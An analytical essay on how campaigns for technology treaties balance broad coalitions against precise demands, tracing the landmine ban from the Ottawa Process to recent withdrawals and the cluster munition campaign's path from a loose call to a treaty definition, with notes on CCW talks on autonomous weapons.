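# Broad coalitions or precise demands in campaigns for technology treaties

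## What campaigners choose and how to judge the result

A technology treaty is an agreement among states to ban or limit a weapon, product or technique. Governments negotiate these treaties, but private groups have often pushed them to do so. Four such campaigns helped produce treaties now in force on anti-personnel landmines (1997), tobacco (2003), nuclear weapons (2017) and cluster munitions (2008), which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. People who want an international agreement on AI safety look to these cases for guidance.

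A campaign for a technology treaty has to choose how broad its coalition will be and how precise its demand will be. Coalition breadth means how many organisations a campaign unites and how far their aims, countries and politics differ. A narrow coalition might be a handful of specialists, while a broad one might include doctors, churches, veterans and trade unions who agree on little else. Demand precision means how exactly a campaign states what it wants to ban or limit. "Ban anti-personnel mines" is fairly precise, because an engineer who examined a device could usually tell whether the ban would cover it. "Reduce the harm that weapons do to civilians" is loose, because it doesn't specify any weapon.

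The breadth of a campaign's coalition and the precision of its demand are separate choices, and every combination of the two has occurred. Discussions of strategy tend to treat them as a single choice between wide and loose or narrow and precise. There is some reason for this, since each new member brings its own reading of the problem and vague wording is the easiest way to keep everyone in. But a campaign can also grow by asking newcomers to accept one fixed demand and leaving them free to disagree about everything else.

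| | Precise demand | Loose demand |
|---|---|---|
| **Wide coalition** | Landmines, 1990s: relief, medical, veterans' and human rights groups called for a total ban on one class of weapon | Small arms, from the late 1990s: hundreds of groups, from gun-control advocates to development agencies, called for action on the spread and misuse of guns |
| **Narrow coalition** | Blinding lasers, early 1990s: the Red Cross and a few allies called for a ban on lasers built to blind | Conventional weapons, 1970s: a few governments and the Red Cross sought limits on weapons that cause excessive suffering |

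A campaign can change boxes as it goes. The cluster munition campaign set out with a loose phrase and ended with a definition.

### How states make a treaty

Campaigners can draft text and lobby or shame governments, but only states can make a treaty. They do it in stages, under rules set out in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Representatives first negotiate a text and then adopt it, which settles the wording but does not bind any state. Adoption normally requires the consent of every state that helped to draw up the text. At an international conference, two-thirds of the states present and voting are enough, unless the same majority chooses a different rule.

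States then sign the treaty. In most large treaties, signing does not yet bind a state to the terms, but the state must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. A state accepts the treaty's duties by ratifying it. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that the gap between signing and ratifying gives a government time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. A state that never signed can usually join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

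A treaty enters into force, meaning that its duties begin to apply, once it meets the conditions negotiators wrote into it. They commonly set a minimum number of ratifications, and can also require that certain kinds of states be among them. If only the number matters, willing states can start without the states that matter most. A list of required states may bring those states in, but it also lets each of them delay the treaty for everyone else.

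The rules on reservations and withdrawal determine how firmly a treaty binds its members. A reservation is a declaration, made when a state joins, that exempts it from particular provisions or changes how they apply to it. Negotiators can prohibit reservations altogether. Otherwise, a reservation must be compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Reservations matter to a campaign that has won an exact ban, because they could weaken it one member at a time. A state can lawfully withdraw only as the treaty itself or the general law of treaties allows.

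A treaty creates duties only for states that consent to it. The main exception is customary law, which also binds other states but develops slowly. Petrova (2025), in *Humanitarian Arms Control I*, notes that states made most weapons law of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries by majority decision, and that some great powers failed to ratify some of it. The rules still bound the states that ratified them, and over time they became customary law.

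### The consensus rule and the CCW

Much disarmament diplomacy works by consensus rather than voting, so any participating state can block a decision. Ebo and Prizeman (2026), two officials of the UN disarmament office, distinguish consensus from unanimity in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*. Consensus exists when no state formally objects, and a state may let a text through while putting its disagreements on record. Governments like the rule because disarmament affects their own security, and they regard an outcome that nobody opposed as more credible and easier to carry out. Critics, notably Mexico, call it a veto in practice. In expert groups that work by consensus, a single government's expert has sometimes blocked a whole report.

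The General Assembly can make decisions by vote. At its eightieth session, in 2025, its disarmament committee adopted 63 proposals, voting on 49 of them. Assembly resolutions are generally only recommendations, but the Assembly can also launch treaty negotiations under its own voting rules, and Ebo and Prizeman see a trend toward its doing so.

The best-known forum that applies the consensus rule to ordinary weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980. Its full title, as printed in the CCW's *Final report* (2025), extends to weapons deemed "Excessively Injurious or to Have Indiscriminate Effects". It came out of the narrow, loose effort of the 1970s. Erickson's *Changing History?* recounts that the Swiss government convened meetings on protecting non-combatants between 1974 and 1977, and that nineteen governments asked the International Committee of the Red Cross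 to consult specialists on weapons that strike indiscriminately. Small states such as Sweden wanted prohibitions, but the superpowers did not, and few private organisations existed to press them. The CCW prohibited the indiscriminate use of landmines and confined them to places outside populated areas. Its critics found it ineffective, full of loopholes and short of members.

The CCW is a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties and leaves the details to later agreements called protocols. It has 128 member states and five protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon. In November 2026 those states met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Stop Killer Robots, the coalition campaigning for such a treaty, counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating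 one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

The changes in wording show how the rule operates. Løvold (2026), a reporter who openly favours a treaty, traced them through successive drafts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". By two o'clock on Saturday morning the protocol had become an "instrument", though one that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and by half past three both had gone. The states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument during 2027 and 2028 and postponed the question of whether it would be legally binding. The Swiss ambassador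 who presided called this a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. That may be true by the standards of the forum, but the result was far less than the majority had wanted.

Campaigners and friendly governments can leave a forum that requires consensus. When CCW members failed to agree on a total landmine ban in 1996, Canada invited the states that wanted one to meet outside the UN framework, without that requirement. Russia and the United States came only as observers, and China stayed away.

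The value of a wide coalition therefore depends on the decision rule. Under consensus, a single hostile government can block a campaign that has a hundred friendly ones, so breadth helps only if it wins over the objectors or at least makes it harder for them to object. Under majority voting, the hundred can go ahead without the objectors, which become holdout states, meaning states that matter to the problem but remain outside the treaty.

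### The demand and the text

A campaign controls its own demand. States control the text they adopt, and the one can be exact where the other is vague.

Legal scholars' standard scheme for grading an agreement's text comes from *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), which rates international rules on obligation, precision and delegation. Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds states. Precision is how unambiguously it defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is how much authority states give third parties, such as courts or agencies, to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules. Each can vary independently, so rating each one high or low gives eight types. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is binding and precise but delegates little. The 1985 ozone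 convention under which it was adopted is just as binding, but most of its commitments are general exhortations. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West declaration on security and cooperation, is moderately precise and deliberately not binding.

Abbott and colleagues point out that vague rules combined with strong delegation are a common and effective answer to uncertainty, so a campaign need not always want the highest score on every measure. The main American antitrust statute, for example, is imprecise, but courts have authority to work out what it means. A vague treaty with no such interpreter is weaker, though it may be a beginning. The ozone convention, for instance, was followed two years later by an exact protocol. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) adds that states often prefer softer arrangements, with less precision or weaker obligations,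 because these have advantages of their own.

Governments and campaigners can turn a loose demand into an exact text by working out the definition during negotiations. Negotiations can also reduce an exact demand to vague language, as happened to the majority's proposal in Geneva. Even then, precision has some value because anyone can compare the demand with the result and see what is missing, whereas a government can claim that almost anything meets a loose demand.

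### Three tests

Success needs a measure that does not depend on how pleased the campaigners were. Three questions will serve for every case.

**Is there a binding text in force?** A declaration does not pass, and neither does a signed treaty still waiting for ratifications.

A treaty's coverage is the share of the regulated thing (weapons, producers, computing power) held by the states it binds. The number of members can be a very misleading guide to coverage, because states that own none of a weapon add no coverage, though they may add to the treaty's moral weight. The landmine treaty had 162 members in 2017, but the United States, Russia and China were not among them.

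**Did behaviour change?** This question is separate from the other two for the same reason that Abbott and colleagues leave compliance out of their definition of legalization. If obedience were part of the meaning of law, it would be impossible to ask whether law produces obedience. Behaviour can change even where coverage is poor. Erickson finds that many of the powerful states outside the landmine treaty have generally complied with its provisions. One possible explanation is stigma, meaning disapproval that makes even outsiders reluctant to do what a treaty forbids. Another is that armies had little need for the mines, whose overall strategic value Erickson rates as low.

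Evidence on behaviour should also be judged partly by its source. Petrova writes that the landmine and cluster munition treaties have no verification system beyond members' own annual reports, and that private organisations fill the gap with yearly reports that name violators. Much of the evidence on compliance therefore comes from organisations with a stake in the treaty. It is still useful, but independent evidence, such as production or trade figures, deserves extra weight.

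### Who deserves the credit

Even if a treaty passes all three tests, it does not follow that the campaign caused it, or that the campaign's breadth or precision made the difference.

The choice of cases can make it hard to judge which campaign methods work. Hall et al. summarise research on cross-border advocacy as having illustrated the power of activist networks, with weapons control among the examples. Readers learn little from research with that emphasis about the networks that failed. If ten successful campaigns all had wide coalitions, breadth could look decisive to someone unaware that forty other wide coalitions had failed. Campaigners also select issues before scholars study them. Bob, in *New Human Rights Issues*, observes that research has mostly followed activists who invoke standards already widely recognised, and asks why major human rights organisations take up some new issues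 and pass over others. If they prefer issues they can win, whatever methods they use will look more effective than they are.

Alcalde (2014), in *Human Security and Disarmament Treaties*, examines what contributed to success and failure in several disarmament campaigns, including the rules of the negotiations. Bosheim, Løvold and Marsh (2024), in *What Can We Learn from Past Humanitarian Disarmament Campaigns?*, draw lessons from shortcomings as well as successes, and report growing concern that this kind of campaigning is losing momentum. Their series is based on interviews and discussions with practitioners, whose inside knowledge of the work may lead them to overestimate how much campaigners control.

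Governments and timing also make it hard to judge how much a coalition achieved. Landmines come close to a natural experiment, since the weapon was the same in the 1970s and the 1990s but only the second push produced a ban. Erickson credits the end of the Cold War, which gave smaller states and private groups room to act against the wishes of the great powers, and Canada's decision to move the talks elsewhere. The comparison is imperfect because the 1990s also had a large campaign, which the 1970s lacked, and much better evidence of harm. Still, crediting the coalition alone would require showing that the ban could have happened without Canada's part.

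The problem itself may matter more than any of this. Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink, in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), a founding book of this research, argued that campaigns do best on issues involving either the denial of legal equality of opportunity or bodily harm to vulnerable people, especially where a short and clear chain of causes leads to someone responsible. The second kind is more relevant to weapons. Activists could persuade the public that the World Bank was answerable for the effects of projects it paid for, but they had more trouble holding the International Monetary Fund answerable for hunger and food riots, where the chain was longer and harder to see.

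If Keck and Sikkink are right, part of a campaign's outcome is settled before it recruits an ally or drafts a demand. But the length of the causal chain between a weapon and the harm it causes is open to dispute. In the 1970s the major powers blamed landmine injuries on irresponsible use by guerrillas and poorly trained armies, which added a careless user to that chain. Evidence of the scale of the harm emerged only in the 1980s, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and as Western aid organisations reached areas that the Vietnam War had affected. Campaigners in the 1990s could use this evidence to argue that the mine itself was indiscriminate, whoever laid it.

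## Many groups behind one absolute demand in the landmine campaign

Six organisations turned that argument into a campaign in October 1992 and called it the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL). Three were American: the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, Human Rights Watch and Physicians for Human Rights. Medico International was German, Handicap International was French, and the Mines Advisory Group, which clears mines, was British. They did quite different work, but all of them kept encountering mines. Jody Williams, the campaign's coordinator, recalls in *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines* (1999) that medical, refugee, children's and development groups had all had to rearrange their programmes because of mines.

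Petrova notes that the simplest mine cost about three dollars, while clearance was slow and expensive. Deminers could never catch up as long as armies and rebels kept buying more. The founders therefore wanted to stop the supply and to stigmatize mines enough that fighters who could easily get them would hesitate to use them. They demanded a total ban on anti-personnel mines, under which nobody could use, produce, stockpile or trade them.

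That demand was absolute as well as precise. A rule that permits only mines that destroy themselves within thirty days is precise but not absolute, and someone has to decide how reliable the self-destruct mechanism must be. A church or a veterans' association could support the total ban without having an opinion on fuses.

### How a loose coalition kept one message

Williams counted more than 1,200 member organisations in 80 countries by 1999. The ICBL had no secretariat or central office. Members met regularly to agree on strategy and plan joint actions, then each group or national campaign chose the work that suited its own mandate and its country's politics. Constant communication, mostly by fax and telephone until well into 1996, held the campaign together. Members who knew what was happening elsewhere could speak with authority at home, and the campaign often learned of developments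 before governments did.

The campaign had no head office to correct members who strayed, so its demand had to be hard to misread. If the campaign had asked for "adequate safeguards", somebody would have had to rule on what was adequate. Because it asked for a total ban, campaigners in Phnom Penh and Washington could speak without consulting each other and still ask for the same thing.

Williams is not a neutral witness on the merits of this arrangement, but the spread of the demand supports her account. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which had far more standing among governments than any campaign group, called for a worldwide ban in February 1994. The UN Secretary-General did the same that September, and in March 1995 Belgium became the first country to ban landmines by law. President Clinton also spoke in September 1994, but he called only for the "eventual elimination" of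 landmines, which sounded similar but committed the United States to no date.

### Putting the burden of proof on armies

The law of war already prohibited indiscriminate attacks and excessive harm to civilians, but it applied case by case, so a commander could always argue that a particular minefield was lawful and useful. The campaign instead weighed all the harm that mines did, including injuries in the decades after a war, against all their military benefit. Petrova describes this as a shift in the burden of proof. Governments that wanted to keep mines now had to show that they were indispensable, not just useful.

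A 1996 Red Cross study of mine use in 26 conflicts concluded that the harm to people far outweighed the weapon's limited military value. The Red Cross wanted a ban, so it had an interest in the result, but the governments that disagreed had little evidence against it. Private groups had also become the main experts on casualties and contamination because they worked in the mined areas.

### The compromise of 1996

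Campaigners persuaded France to ask for a review of the CCW, whose protocol on mines dated from 1980. The review began in October 1995 and ended in May 1996 with Amended Protocol II. The new protocol banned mines that ordinary detectors cannot find, required mines scattered from aircraft or by artillery to destroy or disable themselves, and added duties to record, mark and clear minefields. An annex allowed at most one scattered mine in ten to fail to self-destruct within thirty days, and at most one in a thousand to still work after 120 days.

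The protocol was precise, but for the campaign it was a failure. Armies could still lay ordinary long-lived mines inside fenced and marked fields. They could also scatter any number of self-destructing mines, which a farmer could not tell apart from the long-lived kind. Earlier self-destructing models had proved unreliable and were about as troublesome for deminers as older mines.

The talks did help the campaign in another way, because campaigners built working relationships with officials while lobbying delegates for months. In the spring of 1996 the ICBL used these relationships to ask governments that claimed to favour a ban to identify themselves and meet in Geneva. Some campaigners feared that the governments would take over the effort and weaken it. At the third of these meetings, as the CCW review closed on 3 May, Canada offered to host a conference in October.

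### A negotiation for the willing

The October conference in Ottawa was supposed to produce a plan. At the end, Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, challenged the governments present to negotiate a simple, unambiguous ban within a year. Williams writes that even the states that truly wanted a ban were horrified. But they had just signed a declaration of intent, and refusing would have been awkward.

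The Ottawa Process that followed is the model of a stand-alone negotiation, in which willing governments organise their own treaty conference outside any standing forum. Canada set the aim at the start, and other states decided whether they shared it. A core group, the few governments that lead a treaty process and draft its texts with campaigners, did most of the steering. It included Austria, Belgium, Canada, Norway and South Africa.

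Austria wrote the draft treaty and hosted a first meeting on it in February 1997. Campaigners and friendly governments sought support region by region, with conferences in Maputo, Harare, Tokyo, Stockholm and Ashgabat. In May, at a meeting of the Organisation of African Unity, 25 African governments committed to signing. In June, at a second drafting conference in Brussels, governments could endorse a declaration supporting a total ban. Only those that endorsed it could participate fully in the final talks, though others could attend as observers.

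Those talks opened in Oslo on 1 September 1997, the day after the death of Diana, Princess of Wales, who had drawn a lot of press attention to mines that year. Delegates could decide by a two-thirds majority if they failed to reach consensus. Campaigners sat in the room, and Williams believes their presence made it harder for diplomats to trade the ban away.

### What the United States asked for at Oslo

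The United States had preferred to negotiate on mines in the UN's Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus, and it joined the Ottawa Process only in August 1997. Its delegation came to Oslo with a package of changes:

- an exception for mines in Korea, where American and South Korean troops faced a much larger northern army;
- a changed definition, so that anti-personnel mines packed in the same container as anti-tank mines would count as devices protecting the anti-tank mines;
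- a delay, either by making the treaty wait for the major powers and most mine producers to join or by letting members postpone some duties for nine years;
- stronger verification;
- an easier way out for a member whose supreme national interests were at stake.

Campaigners opposed the package under the slogan "no exceptions, no reservations, no loopholes". Stronger verification would not have damaged the ban, but the other requests would have. Any government with a hostile neighbour could have asked for an exception like the one for Korea. Under the changed definition, the same small mine would have been legal in an American container and illegal elsewhere. If the treaty had to wait for the major powers, China and Russia, which did not want it, could have stopped it from taking effect.

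Jacob Selebi, the South African diplomat who chaired the conference, gave the United States an extra day to find support for its proposals. The United States did not have the votes and withdrew the proposals on 17 September, and the conference adopted the treaty the next day. Williams thinks this may have been the first negotiation to end with a stronger text than the draft it began with. In December 122 states signed the treaty, but the United States did not.

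If the conference had granted the requests, the United States might have joined the treaty, but nobody can say so with confidence, because the Senate would still have had to approve it. It is clearer that the conference would have given up the absolute demand that the ICBL's members had agreed on. An exception for the strongest army in the world would also have made it difficult to tell Cambodia or Angola that mines had no legitimate use.

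### The definition, word by word

The treaty defines an anti-personnel mine as a mine that will disable, wound or kill somebody and is "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". It defines a mine as a munition designed to be placed under, on or near the ground or another surface.

"Designed" means that the ban depends on how a device works, regardless of its label or the intentions of whoever laid it. The ban therefore covers home-made bombs that a victim sets off. "Presence, proximity or contact" includes tripwires and sensors as well as pressure plates. "Of a person" means that the victim triggers the mine. The ban does not apply if a soldier watches the target and fires the mine by wire or radio, because the soldier has decided whom to attack.

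The 1996 protocol's definition was almost the same as the 1997 treaty's, but it covered mines "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person. Campaigners and the Red Cross disliked "primarily" because a government could claim that a mine a pedestrian might set off had another main purpose, such as stopping vehicles. The negotiators left the word out of the treaty, so classifying a mine no longer requires deciding which of its purposes is the main one.

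They replaced it with an exclusion clause, the part of a treaty definition that exempts similar objects from the ban. Armies often fit anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices, which set off the mine when someone tries to remove it. Under the clause, an anti-vehicle mine does not count as an anti-personnel mine just because it has such a device. Petrova calls this the one concession to military requirements. The ICBL objected at Oslo that a sensitive device could kill someone who merely brushed against the mine. The negotiators responded by defining an anti-handling device as one that reacts to tampering or to an attempt to "otherwise intentionally disturb" the mine.

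That adverb did not end the argument. The ICBL, the Red Cross and many member states hold that an anti-vehicle mine that an innocent act can set off is an anti-personnel mine, whatever its maker calls it. Several members, including France and Germany, have held that the treaty does not cover anti-vehicle mines at all. So even this very precise text is disputed on one point, where the campaign's demand was not fully met.

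### Whom the coalition represented

Supporters soon held up the treaty as a victory for "international civil society". One of the sharpest critics, the American law professor Kenneth Anderson, came from inside the movement and had directed the arms division of Human Rights Watch. In a 2000 article on the Ottawa treaty in the *European Journal of International Law*, he argued that nobody had elected the campaigning organisations, that they did not answer to the people they spoke for, and that they mostly talked to other elites, such as diplomats, foundations and UN officials. In his view, governments and international bodies had reason to flatter them because their presence made a treaty look as though the world's peoples had asked for it.

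The best reply is that the campaign did not need to represent anyone. Williams bases its credibility on field experience, and a surgeon does not need to be elected to give good evidence about amputations. Governments made the treaty and had to get it through their own legislatures. The coalition also became less Western over time. Williams concedes that most early work was done in the North, but the campaign later grew in mine-affected countries, and landmine survivors took an active part in the negotiations.

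But Williams also writes that campaigners at Oslo protected "the will of civil society", and Anderson's objection still applies to that claim. A list of 1,200 organisations shows how many groups signed up, but it is weak evidence of how many people cared or how much work each group did. The campaign's breadth seems to have mattered most in 1997, when governments in Africa and elsewhere had to be recruited one at a time and local groups could lobby them. The decisive moves of 1996 came from a few officials and campaigners who knew each other well.

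### Results so far

The treaty needed forty ratifications to enter into force, which it did on 1 March 1999, less than eighteen months after the Oslo conference. It binds 162 states, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

Several of the largest former producers of landmines have joined the treaty, including Belgium, France, Italy and the United Kingdom, but China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States are not members. Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaign's own yearly survey, reports that 94 members have finished destroying their stockpiles, a total of more than 55 million mines. Estimates from before the full-scale war in Ukraine put Russia's stockpile alone at over 26 million.

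More than fifty states once made anti-personnel mines. Landmine Monitor lists twelve that still do or have not ruled it out, and only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be making them now. Legal trade had practically stopped by the late 1990s. These changes extend well beyond the treaty's members, but cheap home-made mines have partly replaced factory-made ones. In 2024, home-made mines caused 2,077 recorded casualties, compared with 1,540 from factory-made anti-personnel mines.

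Total casualties have probably fallen since the 1990s, but the size of the fall is uncertain. In the 1990s people commonly cited an estimate of 26,000 victims a year. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) reports that the campaign's researchers recorded 6,929 in 2025, ten per cent more than the year before and the highest total since 2020. That count certainly misses some cases, and it includes victims of other unexploded munitions. About half of the 2025 casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined the treaty.

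The United States is the best test of whether the treaty influences countries that have not joined. It stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992. Its last known use of one was a single incident in Afghanistan in 2002, according to Pentagon records cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran images appear to show land mines scattered by U.S. forces* (2026). For more than twenty years American practice hardly changed, even as stated policy changed repeatedly. The Obama administration ended production in 2014 and spoke of eventually joining, Just Security reported. The first Trump administration allowed production and use again in 2020, the Stimson Center notes, and in 2022 President Biden again made joining the goal.

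Petrova takes that restraint as evidence of stigma, but it could equally mean that the army had little need for mines, and events since 2024 favour that explanation. In November and December 2024 the Biden administration sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, though it had said it wanted to join the treaty. A memorandum from the Department of War (2025), the renamed Pentagon, then cancelled the Biden policy and removed geographic limits on using mines. It still bans long-lived mines, and every new mine must destroy itself within thirty days.

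In March 2026 American aircraft apparently scattered anti-tank mines near the Iranian city of Shiraz. The experts who examined the photographs saw no anti-personnel mines, but the Gator system that dropped the anti-tank mines often carries both kinds. It is one of the mixed systems that the United States tried to exempt at Oslo. In a letter, *US use of air-dropped landmine systems in Iran* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked the defence secretary whether the containers also held anti-personnel mines.

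### The members that left

Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have become the first states to leave the Ottawa Treaty. Poland left last, on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Lithuania had already left the cluster munition treaty in March 2025. All five governments said they were leaving the Ottawa Treaty because Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 had transformed their security. Russia never joined the treaty and has laid mines throughout that war, and the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states argued that their own forces should have the same options for defending NATO's eastern border. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in, so a border with Russia was not enough by itself to make a state leave.

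The campaign responds by pointing to what happens after a war. Mark Hiznay, an editor of *Landmine Monitor* (2025), warned that if these countries use mines, clearing the land and helping the victims could take decades. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) has not softened its demand to win the five back. Its *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) still calls for an end to use, production, transfer and stockpiling "by any actor under any circumstances".

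Ukraine could not leave the treaty as its neighbours did, because a state that is at war when its six-month notice period ends remains bound until the conflict is over. It instead told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty for the duration of the war, arguing that an international armed conflict permits this (UN News, 2025). Landmine Monitor calls the suspension unlawful, and Canada and the UN also reject it. The treaty's wording supports them, since members promise "never under any circumstances" to use anti-personnel mines. Landmine Monitor also found growing signs that Ukraine has used these mines, though the scale remains unclear.

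The treaty's exact wording left the five governments no way to interpret it as permitting minefields, so they had to ask their parliaments to approve withdrawal and then announce it publicly. This slowed the withdrawals but did not prevent them. All five still belong to Amended Protocol II, so the compromise that the campaign rejected in 1996 is again the main international rule on mines along most of NATO's border with Russia.

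## A loose phrase turned into a definition in the cluster munition campaign

The landmine campaign settled on its demand before it began recruiting, but the groups that campaigned against cluster munitions a decade later formed a coalition first and then spent years disagreeing about whether to ask for a ban.

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions or bomblets, over a wide area. During an attack the bomblets hit whoever is in the area, including civilians. Those that fail to explode remain in fields and streets, where they kill civilians later, much as landmines do. The Red Cross estimates that 10 to 40 per cent fail in practice, according to *Cluster Munitions*, a chapter of an online course on arms control.

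Better fuses could in principle reduce the number of duds, but they would not protect people standing where the bomblets fall. A government that worried only about duds could therefore ask for improved cluster munitions, and much of the argument over the next five years was about whether better munitions would be enough.

A ban also looked harder to win than the one on landmines. Armies valued cluster munitions more, and NATO had planned to use them against the larger forces of the Warsaw Pact. Cluster munitions had also caused far fewer casualties than landmines were likely to have caused. A 2007 survey led by Handicap International confirmed 13,306 casualties worldwide and estimated the true total at no less than 55,000 and perhaps 100,000.

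### A call that everyone could sign

In 2003 American and British forces fired cluster munitions into populated parts of Iraq, and about ten organisations decided to work together against the weapon. The leaders of the landmine campaign did not want to take it on because they feared it would divide their attention and money, so the groups launched a separate Cluster Munition Coalition in The Hague on 13 November 2003. The Dutch foreign minister, whose government had helped to pay for the launch, told them that "the world needs better cluster bombs".

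Some members were not far from his position. *Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie 2009) gives the fullest account of their disagreements. Borrie, a former New Zealand diplomat, watched much of the process from close by. Norway, which led the process, paid for his research, but he is frank about the coalition's weaknesses. Several members wanted a total ban, but Human Rights Watch, Landmine Action and Mines Action Canada, which knew the CCW best, would not support one. They preferred a moratorium while governments dealt with the problems, and some wanted to start with the "worst culprits" among existing models.

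The coalition settled on a call to end the use, production and trade of cluster munitions "until their humanitarian problems have been resolved". Nobody had to say what the problems were or whether engineers could solve them, so members that wanted a ban could believe the problems would never be resolved, even if a government that had ordered a new fuse thought they nearly were.

Some of the coalition's leaders thought this ambiguity helped them talk to hesitant governments. Thomas Nash, its coordinator, came to see it as an obstacle, because neither the groups he tried to recruit nor the officials he lobbied could tell what the coalition wanted. Borrie calls 2004 and 2005 its wilderness years. The coalition also lacked money and a government willing to lead, so the wording was only part of the problem. But the loose demand did not produce the growth expected of such demands.

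In October 2004, Rae McGrath, founder of the Mines Advisory Group, argued within the coalition for a ban. He said armies had long known that many bomblets failed and had simply dropped more of them. He saw no evidence that self-destruct devices would change much, and argued that even a bomblet that never failed would strike everyone in the target area. Nash and Richard Moyes of Landmine Action had reached the same conclusion as McGrath, but the coalition's steering committee did not change its call.

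Evidence about governments' claims helped the campaign. In 2005 Brian Rappert, an academic working in Britain, searched years of British official statements on behalf of Landmine Action. The government said it had balanced military need against harm to civilians, but Rappert found that it had gathered no information of its own on the harm. As in the landmine campaign, the aim was to make the weapon's owners prove their case.

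### Belgium, Lebanon and the move out of the CCW

Handicap International called for a worldwide ban on 2 February 2005, before the coalition did. Its Belgian section took the idea to parliament and found sponsors in two rival parties. Arms companies asked for an exception for munitions with fewer than ten bomblets and a failure rate below one per cent, and workers at one firm demonstrated to keep their jobs. The lower house rejected the exception and passed a national ban in February 2006 by 112 votes to 2, with 22 abstentions.

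Belgium then passed a second law, which exempted munitions designed only to destroy armoured vehicles and unable to saturate an area indiscriminately. Petrova, in a 2007 study that Borrie quotes, concluded that this consensus depended on vague wording, which campaigners, soldiers and manufacturers could each interpret as they wished. The campaigners presented Belgium abroad as the first country to ban the weapon and said little about the second law.

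In July and August 2006 Israel fired huge numbers of cluster munitions into southern Lebanon. Participants in the later negotiations disagree about how much this war mattered. Norway's government had already promised in 2005 to work for a ban, and the Belgian law had encouraged Norwegian officials. But the war made the danger visible to the public in many countries just before the CCW's members met in November to decide whether to negotiate on the weapon. Veterans of the landmine campaign had advised the coalition to wait for that meeting before giving up on the CCW. When the members again failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty, Norway announced that it would hold its own conference.

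### What the Oslo Declaration left open

The conference met in Oslo on 22 and 23 February 2007 and began the Oslo Process, a stand-alone negotiation modeled on the Ottawa Process. The states that endorsed the conference's declaration promised to conclude a legally binding treaty by 2008. The treaty would ban using, making, transferring or stockpiling "cluster munitions that cause unacceptable harm to civilians".

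That phrase has two meanings. It can refer to all cluster munitions, on the view that they all cause such harm, or only to the ones that do. Norway's letter of invitation had referred to "those" cluster munitions, which pointed to the narrower reading. The draft declaration left out the word, and British and other European officials noticed. Germany wanted to insert its own definition. Steffen Kongstad, the Norwegian diplomat in charge, kept his draft and left the definition for later.

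Nobody knew until the last day how many governments would accept the text, and delegates from NATO countries telephoned their capitals. Canada spoke first in favour, followed by Italy, Lebanon, Finland and Britain. In the end 46 of the 49 states endorsed it, including France, Germany and Britain, which had all produced or used cluster munitions. Japan, Poland and Romania did not. Most NATO members that endorsed the text added that the talks would still have to determine which munitions caused unacceptable harm.

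The declaration described the weapon loosely, but it listed the forbidden acts, required a binding treaty and set a deadline. A government that had endorsed it could still argue for exempting its own bomblets, but would have had trouble arguing against a treaty or for ten more years of talks. If Norway had insisted on a definition in February 2007, it would probably have lost several of the states with stockpiles. Campaigners feared losing them even with the loose wording.

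The framing also shaped the later debate, because states that wanted an exemption had promised to act on harm to civilians and so had to show that their weapon did not cause it. The new process also prompted the CCW to act, and in November 2007 its members agreed to negotiate "while striking a balance between military and humanitarian considerations". Under those terms, a government could defend a weapon simply by saying that its army needed it.

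### Three blank spaces

About fifteen governments known as the "like-minded" states, most of them American allies, worked together to limit the ban. Denmark, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain were especially active. In April 2007, Germany circulated a proposal to ban "unreliable" and "inaccurate" munitions but allow "reliable" ones, with failure rates of no more than one per cent, for another ten years.

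A core group of seven steered the process: Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway and Peru. The group's first draft, for a meeting of 68 states in Lima in May 2007, banned what it called a "prohibited cluster munition". The like-minded states took this to mean that other kinds would remain legal. France asked to discuss definitions first, but Austria negotiated a later slot for them, so the Lima talks opened with clearance and help for victims. Many of the newcomers were developing countries that cared most about those subjects.

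Nash and Moyes feared that the core group would give way and divide cluster munitions into good and bad. On 26 October Nash wrote to its members and urged them to define the whole class, ban it and only then consider exclusions. The draft that Austria sent out three weeks before the next conference, in Vienna, took this approach. Its operative articles no longer contained the words "unacceptable harm". States would promise "never under any circumstances" to use cluster munitions, and the definition covered any munition designed to release explosive submunitions. The draft then said "It does not mean the following" and left three lettered lines, each containing only dots.

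A state that wanted to keep a weapon now had to propose words for one of the blanks and defend them in front of all the others. For Vienna, 138 states registered, twice as many as in Lima. Most had no cluster munitions and saw no reason for exceptions. The newcomers made the text stricter, rather than vaguer as might be expected, because they joined after the process had set its direction and had nothing to protect.

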